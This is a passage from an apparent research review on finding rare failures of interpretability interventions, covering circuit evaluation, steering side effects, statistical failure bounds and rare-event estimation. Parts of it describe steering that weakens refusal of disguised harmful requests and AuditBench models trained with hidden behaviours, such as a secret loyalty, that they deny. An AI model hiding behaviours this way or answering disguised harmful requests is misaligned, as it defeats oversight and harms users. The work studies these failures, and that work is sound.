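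For each input, they recorded the probability that the full model gave to every possible next token. They then ran the model again with resample ablation of everything outside the circuit, using activations from a second prompt of the same type. To compare the two sets of probabilities, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)]

where P(t) is the full model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. If the full model is certain of one token, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the circuit gives that token. A divergence of 0.7 then means a probability of about a half, and a divergence of 5 means less than 1%.

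The researchers combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement prompts to make a million pairs, then read the ten worst pairs for each circuit. The name circuit had a mean divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. In the input from its worst pair, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives someone a basketball. The full model continued with "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them".

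Kisses and necklaces appeared in six of the ten worst pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when the input contains romantic objects. The ten pairs alone are weak evidence for this, because they contain only six different sentences, three of them about basketballs, and the dataset has only eight objects. But when they grouped the whole sample by object, the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces at the highest percentiles, as it did on some other objects.

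The year circuit did much better, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the full model's. These cases arose, predictably, because the input had a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, while the replacement prompt had a year ending in 01, which allows almost any.

### Is the explanation wrong, or the replacement?

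The replacement prompts caused part of the divergence. In the worst case for the name circuit, the replacement sentence was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, and "them" is a natural way to continue it. Seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit used the same replacement prompt, and the circuit often predicted "file", a parameter that appeared only in that prompt.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore repeated the test with replacements that matched the input more closely. In the name task, for example, the replacement had to mention the same object and place as the input.

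| Circuit | Mean, any replacement | Maximum, any replacement | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

They defend the harsher test by arguing that the published account of the name circuit doesn't depend on the object or the place, so changing them should not matter. The circuit also has serious failures under the milder test. Its worst divergence is still 15 times its mean, and in the worst matched cases it confidently predicts the giver's name instead of the recipient's.

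Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that replacing everything outside a circuit changes what the components inside it receive, so they may compute something they never compute in the intact model. To measure the consequences, they compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, scoring each circuit by KL divergence on one set of prompts and by how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on another. Among circuits from four automatic discovery methods, the circuit with the better KL score reproduced the behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

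Small and large edits to the published year circuit produced reversals in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring selected signals from the intact model corrected 96 of 100 persistent reversals. The measure of behaviour also relies on replaced activations, so it is not a neutral standard. Anyone who finds an input that the explanation gets wrong should repeat the test with several types of replacement. If only one type produces the failure, the failure is weak evidence against the explanation.

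### A bound on the high percentiles

The worst case in a sample may not be the worst case overall, but a sample can put an upper limit on a high percentile. The 99th percentile is the divergence that 99% of pairs do not exceed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved that the sixth-largest divergence among 1,049 independently drawn pairs is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. On average, about 10.5 of the 1,049 pairs lie above the true 99th percentile. The sixth-largest value is too low only if five or fewer do, which happens less than 5% of the time.

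In general, let x_p be the true value at percentile p, n the number of samples and ε a safety margin. The estimate x̂ is the ⌈(p + ε)n⌉-th smallest value in the sample, where the brackets mean rounding up. Then

Pr(x̂ ≥ x_p) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. The example has p = 0.99 and ε = 0.005. A cruder formula, Hoeffding's inequality, would require 59,915 samples for the same confidence.

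The million pairs reuse the same inputs and replacements, so they are not independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as 1,000 samples, which lowers the confidence for the 99th percentile to about 93%. The bound also sets no limit on the worst 1% of pairs, and it covers only sentences from the same templates.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

An explanation of how a model reaches its answers should also account for the wrong ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested one hand-made circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit on the name task, where GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

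This gap barely shows in overall agreement because the model rarely makes errors. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts and reproduce none of its mistakes. But rarity does not fully explain why discovery methods miss the errors. On a set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in a Gemma model were ones the model got wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

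Many errors are also close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, some gaps on the science questions shrank or disappeared, but the gaps on the name task persisted.

To find out what the hand-made name circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues restored attention heads at particular token positions, choosing the additions that recovered the most of the model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

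Zhang and colleagues found that the object in the sentence mattered. In the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced, they changed the information that the restored heads took from the object, as though the word had been "snack", and the right name came back in 107 cases. This supports the suspicion from 2024 that components outside the circuit respond to the object, although it does not establish that romance is involved. It is also a reason to study exceptions in detail, since the errors led to a part of the mechanism that the average score had not revealed.

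### Do different samples give different circuits?

A failure may be specific to one version of a circuit, because discovery methods do not always return the same circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three sources of variation: which examples the researcher samples, how the prompts are phrased, and which single input the researcher uses to score the finished circuit.

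Better scoring of connections can reduce the first. A widely used method, EAP-IG, changes the input in small steps and multiplies a connection's total change in activation by the average slope of the output. Suppose an activation changes by 0 in the first of two steps and by 2 in the second, and the slopes are 5 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 2 by the average slope of 3, which gives 6. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply each slope by the change in its own step, which gives 0 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the steep slope in the step where the activation did not change adds nothing. Circuits found with their method overlapped across resampled datasets at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

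Rephrasing is harder to deal with. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. In one example, Wu, Tonin and Cevher used a circuit from one sentence to encourage a plural verb in another, but the model favoured a singular verb. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

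Circuits with different connections can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common or rare tokens, for the task of copying a token from earlier in a prompt. The circuits differed, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To see whether a new phrasing is an exception, researchers should therefore run the old circuit on it, not only compare diagrams.

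Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The tests detected the difference in those six models. In the main experiment, the tests could still have missed differences in accuracy below about 1 to 3 percentage points.

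The third source of variation can produce false alarms. A common score is

U = |1 − (change in circuit's output)/(change in model's output)|

where both changes result from switching between two contrasting inputs. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, U is 5. If the changes are 0.5 and 0.4, U is only 0.2, although the gap between circuit and model is twice as large. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that the most extreme scores usually came from such small denominators. A researcher who ranks inputs by U will therefore mostly find inputs on which the model itself hardly reacts.

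### Steering that passes the ordinary tests

Whether steering has dangerous exceptions also depends on which prompts the researcher tries. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four chat models to reduce these needless refusals. They then tested the models on harmful requests, worded either plainly or in ways designed to get past a model's safeguards. The results for difference-of-means steering, whose training examples included refusals of harmful requests, were:

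| Model | Borderline harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen, 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama, 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma, 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Four other steering methods also lowered safety on adversarial requests in every model. A developer who tested only the plain requests could have concluded that steering had almost no side effects.

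Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that adversarial wording makes a harmful request's activations more like those of a harmless one, so steering meant for harmless requests moves it too. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's position on a line is above 0. A plainly harmful request sits at 5, a harmless request that the model needlessly refuses sits at 1, and a disguised harmful request sits at 1.2. Steering by −2 moves them to 3, −1 and −0.8. The model now answers the harmless request and still refuses the plainly harmful one, but it also answers the disguised one.

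The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations from one layer of the Qwen model, in which disguised requests lay much closer to harmless ones. The plot fits the explanation but does not test it. A direct test would move the disguised requests' activations back towards those of plain harmful requests and check whether the model then refused.

Steering for other purposes can have the same side effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the effect grew with model size, and that removing the part of the vector related to refusal only partly restored safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports more success with an optimised correction. In three models steered on traits such as power-seeking, adversarial prompts succeeded no more often with the corrected vectors than without steering. The overlap with refusal may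 therefore be a flaw of particular vectors more than a limit on steering in general.

These studies look for prompts that make a steered model unsafe. Hardly any published work searches directly for prompts on which steering doesn't have its intended effect. *FaithSteer-BENCH* comes closest, because it sets the steering strength in advance and then applies a fixed list of changes to the prompts. In one test on Llama-2-7B, adding a role for the model to play lowered the steering score from 0.78 to 0.67. But the list doesn't change in response to the results. Azizi and colleagues used measurements of the model to find harmful directions, but they searched over steering vectors, not inputs.

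Researchers could search for these inputs directly by holding the vector and its strength fixed and rewording the prompt until steering did nothing or had the opposite of its intended effect. Fan and colleagues' classifier could reduce the computation needed, since it predicts many failures from an answer's first few tokens.

### What each kind of search can find

If one input in 10,000 is an exception, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of containing one. But if the sample does contain exceptions, their share of it is a fair estimate of how common they are, which the other methods cannot provide.

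A sample of a million would contain about 100 of these exceptions. Nobody can read a million outputs, so the researcher ranks them by score and finds the exceptions only if they rank near the top. If an odd replacement prompt or a small denominator gives 5,000 other inputs worse scores, a list of the ten worst will contain none of the exceptions. Despite its title, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* used this kind of ranking and did not alter any input to make the circuit do worse.

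A guided search alters the inputs, using each result to choose the next attempt. It can reach inputs that a random sample would almost never contain, which matters if an attacker can choose the input. But it may exploit a flaw in the score, produce nonsensical inputs, or get stuck near its starting point. Finding one such input also doesn't show how often they occur in normal use.

People are slow at all of this, but they are good at noticing what failures have in common and can think of inputs outside the dataset. For example, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso wonder how the name circuit would perform if Mary were secretly planning to give someone an atomic bomb. Sampling from the eight objects in their dataset could not show this.

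### What an empty search shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks are not necessarily low when expert testers find none. A search that finds no exceptions is stronger evidence that there are none if it was likely to find any that existed. Researchers can measure that likelihood by planting exceptions and checking whether the same search finds them.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and then ran all 4,096 prompts in a defined set for each secret, so they knew which prompts revealed it. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in an expected 41% of these combinations.

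A search of 256 of the 4,096 prompts covers one sixteenth of them, so the chance of missing all of k leaking prompts is roughly (15/16)^k, which is 94% for one prompt, 52% for ten and 4% for fifty. Finding no leaks in a search of this size is therefore good evidence against widespread leaks but almost no evidence against a single one.

Guided searches need the same check. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best version of a tool that had another model write many varied prompts. Steering the models towards honesty gave 22.3%, which is worse than chat alone, so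 access to a model's activations doesn't automatically make a search better.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If a search that finds 58% of planted behaviours comes up empty, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.42)/(0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

That is a real reduction, but it is far from proof of absence. The calculation assumes that the search never raises a false alarm and that natural exceptions are as easy to find as planted ones. The second assumption is doubtful because, in AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but did much worse on models that had learned it from examples. Repeating the search may not help much, because some behaviours are consistently harder to find. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a concern for animal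 welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

For ablation, a researcher could train a copy of the model to produce the behaviour through a second mechanism on one narrow topic, confirm that the ablation fails there, and see whether the search finds the topic. Planting several kinds of exception would show which kinds the search tends to miss.

### Searching again after a repair

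Once researchers have used the exceptions to improve an explanation, they need other inputs to test it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their extended circuit on prompts they had not used to build it. On those prompts, the extended circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit did, but 106 fewer of its correct answers. A researcher who rechecked only the original failures would have missed the drop in matched correct answers.

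The same applies to steering. Goyal and Daumé note that developers could tune a vector using known adversarial prompts, but the protection might not extend to new ones. After any such change, the old search results describe a vector that is no longer in use, so developers have to search again. They have to check for other kinds of failure besides those that prompted the repair, including on inputs that the old version handled correctly.

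## What does a high success rate prove about rare failures?

A test on randomly chosen inputs can put an upper limit on how often an intervention is likely to fail in similar use, but it cannot show that the intervention never fails. Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large test, and even a large test can mislead if its inputs differ from those in real use or if someone is choosing inputs to cause a failure. Researchers can now estimate some failure rates that are too low to measure directly, but they have checked the smallest of these estimates only in tiny models.

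### The rule of three

Suppose an intervention fails on a share p of inputs. It works on a random input with probability 1 − p, and on n independent random inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

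p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a system used a million times a day. Supporting a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

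The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, a test of 3,000 inputs would produce a perfect score at most 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error and n is the sample size. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. The paper, written for doctors running small trials, warns them not to infer that a treatment is harmless because nobody in the trial was harmed.

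If some tests fail, the limit is the failure rate p at which this few failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For 10 failures in 1,000 tests, it is about 1.7%, so an intervention with a 99% success rate in testing could fail 17,000 times in a million uses rather than the expected 10,000. For 1,000 failures in 100,000 tests, the limit drops to about 1.05%. More testing makes the estimate more precise, but the limit won't stay below the true failure rate for long.

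### Where the calculation goes wrong

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader is right. Tests of interventions can easily violate all three assumptions.

Suppose the 3,000 inputs are 30 rewordings of each of 100 questions, and an intervention that works on one wording nearly always works on the others. The test then contains little more than 100 independent results, and the limit on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts, which provides a lot of evidence about those prompts but much less about others.

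Testing each prompt only once has the opposite weakness, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test therefore needs to use the same sampling settings as the deployed system.

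Researchers also break independence when they choose the layer, direction or strength that scores best on the test itself. If 20 settings each fail on 1 input in 1,000, each has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 fresh inputs, and the chance that at least one setting gets a perfect score is 64%. The researcher has to test the chosen setting again on new inputs before applying the rule.

A change in how people use the system can matter even more. In the earlier example of clarifying questions, ablation failed on 30% of medical requests and 0.5% of others, for an overall rate of 2%. If medical requests grew from 5% of use to half, the overall rate would rise to about 15%, with no change to the model or the intervention. The same problem can exist even when a test finds no failures. If 150 of 3,000 inputs are medical and none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate for medical requests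 alone is 3/150, or 2%. Instructions can also change the rate, as they did in McKenzie and colleagues' tests of recovery from steering.

The grader also limits what a test can prove. If it misses a random fifth of failures, a perfect score on 3,000 inputs supports an upper limit of only 1 in 800 on the failure rate. If it never recognises one type of failure, no number of tests will reveal that type. A grader that wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 inputs would produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests, and someone would have to check them. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports that 6.1% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS were gibberish. Counting these as failures would add 61,000 incidents per million uses.

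### When someone chooses the inputs

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs, and an attacker does not have to draw from that mix. Two steered models might each fail once in a million uses. The first always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while the second has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt. Ordinary users would see the same number of failures from both. But an attacker who finds a prompt that defeats the first model can make it fail every time, while the second still takes about a million attempts per failure.

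A high average success rate gives some assurance against an attacker who guesses blindly, because rarer failures take more guesses to find. It gives much less against one who learns from each attempt, and almost none once a working prompt has been published. Most of the models that Goyal and Daumé steered, for example, lost far more safety on adversarial requests than on plain ones. A larger random sample doesn't help, because it only measures the same average more precisely.

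### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

The same arithmetic applied when aircraft began to rely on computers for critical functions. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

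Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement would not save enough time. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

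They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Language models resemble this case more than flight controls do, because developers can run many copies and test them faster than people use them. Three million tests may be feasible, but the three billion needed to support a failure rate of one in a billion would be much harder, especially if each test is a long task.

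Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system that has not failed yet is likely to keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion about its reliability, the probability that it survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Similarly, after 3,000 successful uses, it has an even chance of no failure in the next 3,000 and only a 0.3% chance of none in the next million. Someone who already had good reason to think the system reliable would expect better odds, but that reason has to come from something other than the test.

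They considered several places it could come from:

- Past products made in the same way. If all n earlier products met the target, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. This also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.
- The system's structure. Engineers can calculate the reliability of the whole from its parts, but only if they understand how the parts interact and whether they fail together.
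- Proofs. These can establish properties of a formal description, but the description may not match the real system or its surroundings.
- Small changes to a trusted design. Each change can still introduce a new fault.

Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the gain to be dramatic. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

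For steering and ablation, most of this other evidence is weak. A researcher with ten reliable steering vectors has some reason to trust an eleventh, but behaviours differ so much in how well they can be steered that the first ten may be a poor guide. Understanding the mechanism would help most, because a researcher could then predict which inputs the intervention should fail on. The exceptions described so far show that researchers rarely understand the mechanism that well.

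Computing has since become far cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once engineers can run enormous simulated tests, confidence depends more on whether the simulation and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The same shift is likely with language models, where running 3 million prompts may be easier than showing that the prompts represent real use and that the grader judges the responses correctly.

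### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by looking more often where failures are likely, then correcting for the bias. If p(x) is the probability of input x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures

Suppose a steered model fails on 1% of questions about a topic that makes up 1 in 10,000 uses, and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. If a researcher draws 500 of 1,000 test questions from this topic, the model will fail on about 5. The topic is 5,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimated overall failure rate is 5/(5,000 × 1,000), or one in a million. A random sample of normal use would contain only about one failure per million questions.

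The weakness is that the researcher has to know roughly where to look. If the model also fails on another rare topic that hardly appears in the test, the estimate will almost certainly be too low. In theory the method is right on average, but only because the second topic would appear in a very small share of tests and get an enormous weight in them.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that does not have to find any failures. They used models with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on random strings of tokens. The true probabilities, which they established by running about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these events even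 once.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations and calculates how much of the probability lies in the region that would produce the rare token. The better of its two versions splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. This gives the right answer if the two parts vary independently, but if large values of both tend to occur together, the method will underestimate how often their combined effect is extreme.

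Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because some failures may be too hard to find. They compare this to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but you can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random.

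Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried to avoid both searching for inputs and using artificial combinations. Their method, multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It samples activations from a fitted distribution and scores each by how close the rare token is to becoming the top prediction. It keeps the highest scorers, copies them, varies the copies slightly without letting their scores fall below the cutoff for that round, and repeats. If a tenth survive each round and the token becomes the top prediction after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

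On the same small models and tokens, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, because it found no input that caused them. The older extrapolation method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It also badly underestimated some probabilities, apparently because the fitted distribution did not match the extremes of the real activations.

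Which method is best depends on which errors matter more. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the formula with

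∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = q

The small number ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal, and multilevel splitting did best in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied in the two-layer model. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates much more, the older extrapolation method beat multilevel splitting because its estimates were usually too high. Both formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that an honest estimate gets a forecaster the best average score.

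Even the ground-truth probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain, because they are measured by sampling. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

Work on larger models has mostly used different definitions of a rare event. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They sampled from a steered copy that gave such answers more often, then weighted the results to match the original model. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, and ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples to do as well. Steering does not have to work every time here, because the weights correct for how often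 it works. But ordinary rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models, including two frontier ones, to estimate how often prompts make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. This failure is easier to grade than most because a program can measure resource use directly.

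### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small tests to larger ones. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can still appear safe in a single test. The highest probabilities in a sample therefore provide information about the danger even when no answer has shown the behaviour.

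Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^(−3.2), or 0.06%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^(−2.56), or 0.3%. In practice, they transformed the ten highest probabilities with −ln(−ln p), which makes this pattern linear, and fitted a straight line to the results.

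The forecasts were tested on requests for dangerous information, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been large.

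They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt is used once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even when each prompt is low-risk. If 100,000 prompts each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

They tested extrapolations only up to about a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much. They assumed that later prompts came from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The forecast also relies on a line fitted to only ten values, so a different sample of prompts can change it noticeably.

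### What an intervention would require

None of these studies estimated how often steering or ablation has exceptions. To estimate that rate, researchers would first need to define exceptions so that a program can detect them in a complete answer, and choose the mix of prompts to measure the rate over. Importance sampling over prompts also requires the probability of each prompt in that mix. Those probabilities are known for random strings of tokens, but researchers would need a separate model to estimate them for real users' prompts.

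Researchers would also have to take all measurements with the intervention switched on. Steering shifts the activations and changes those in later layers, so a distribution fitted to the ordinary model would describe the wrong system. Ablation causes a problem for methods that rescale activations to have equal variation in every direction. If researchers ablate a direction at the layer they are studying, it has no variation left to rescale, so they would have to leave it out. These methods may also generate extreme activations that no prompt can produce, in which case the estimate would include failures that cannot happen.

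Forecasting from the riskiest prompts is the easiest of these methods to adapt, because it needs only repeated answers and a grader. With 1,000 prompts and 100 answers to each, a researcher could estimate how often an ablation fails on each prompt and extrapolate from the ten worst. But if every answer succeeds, the researcher has no failures to extrapolate from, and if the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt either always works or always fails.

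Sudden failures are the hardest case. In the two-coordinate toy example, removing x always works on inputs like A and never works on inputs like B. A sample containing only inputs like A would show no gradual rise in risk to warn researchers that inputs like B exist. Researchers could test how much this matters by planting exceptions of known frequency in a copy of the model, some gradual and some sudden, and comparing each method's estimates with the true rates. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 would be a good starting point because it is still high enough to check by ordinary sampling.

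## Can all inputs be covered, by testing or by proof?

Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt, but a test or a proof can sometimes cover a whole group of prompts at once. This works only if the model processes every prompt in the group in the same way. Researchers have produced such proofs for very small models on simple tasks. For larger models, measures of test coverage are poor predictors of where the model fails, and existing proofs cover very little.

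### Why exhaustive testing is impossible

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different prompts of exactly 20 tokens. At a billion prompts a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts, and testing them at a million a second would take about three million years. Many real prompts are also far longer than 20 tokens.

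In theory, a finite test can sometimes guarantee a result for every input. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) studies transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that store numbers with fixed precision. It proves that if two of them agree on every input up to a certain length, they also agree on every longer input. The proof uses a machine that reads an input token by token and tracks both transformers. The machine can pass through only a limited number of states before repeating one, so any state that a long input can reach can also be reached by a short one.

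*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the required length is exponentially large in the worst case for fixed-precision transformers. Without the limit on precision, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length in general, even for transformers with two layers. There are already 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so the theorem is no practical help in testing a language model.

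### A coverage argument in three steps

A tester who cannot run every input needs a reason to think that the inputs already tested represent the rest. A coverage argument provides one in three steps:

1. Divide the inputs into classes.
2. Show that the mechanism treats all the inputs in a class alike.
3. Test at least one input from every class.

In the earlier toy example, a behaviour occurs whenever x + y is more than 2, and a researcher ablates x to stop it. Suppose the researcher puts all the inputs that trigger the behaviour into one class and tests only (3, 0.5). The ablation works on that input, but it would be wrong to conclude that it works on the whole class, because the behaviour continues on (1, 2.5). A better division separates inputs with y up to 2 from those with y above 2. Only y matters after the ablation, so one test in each class is enough.

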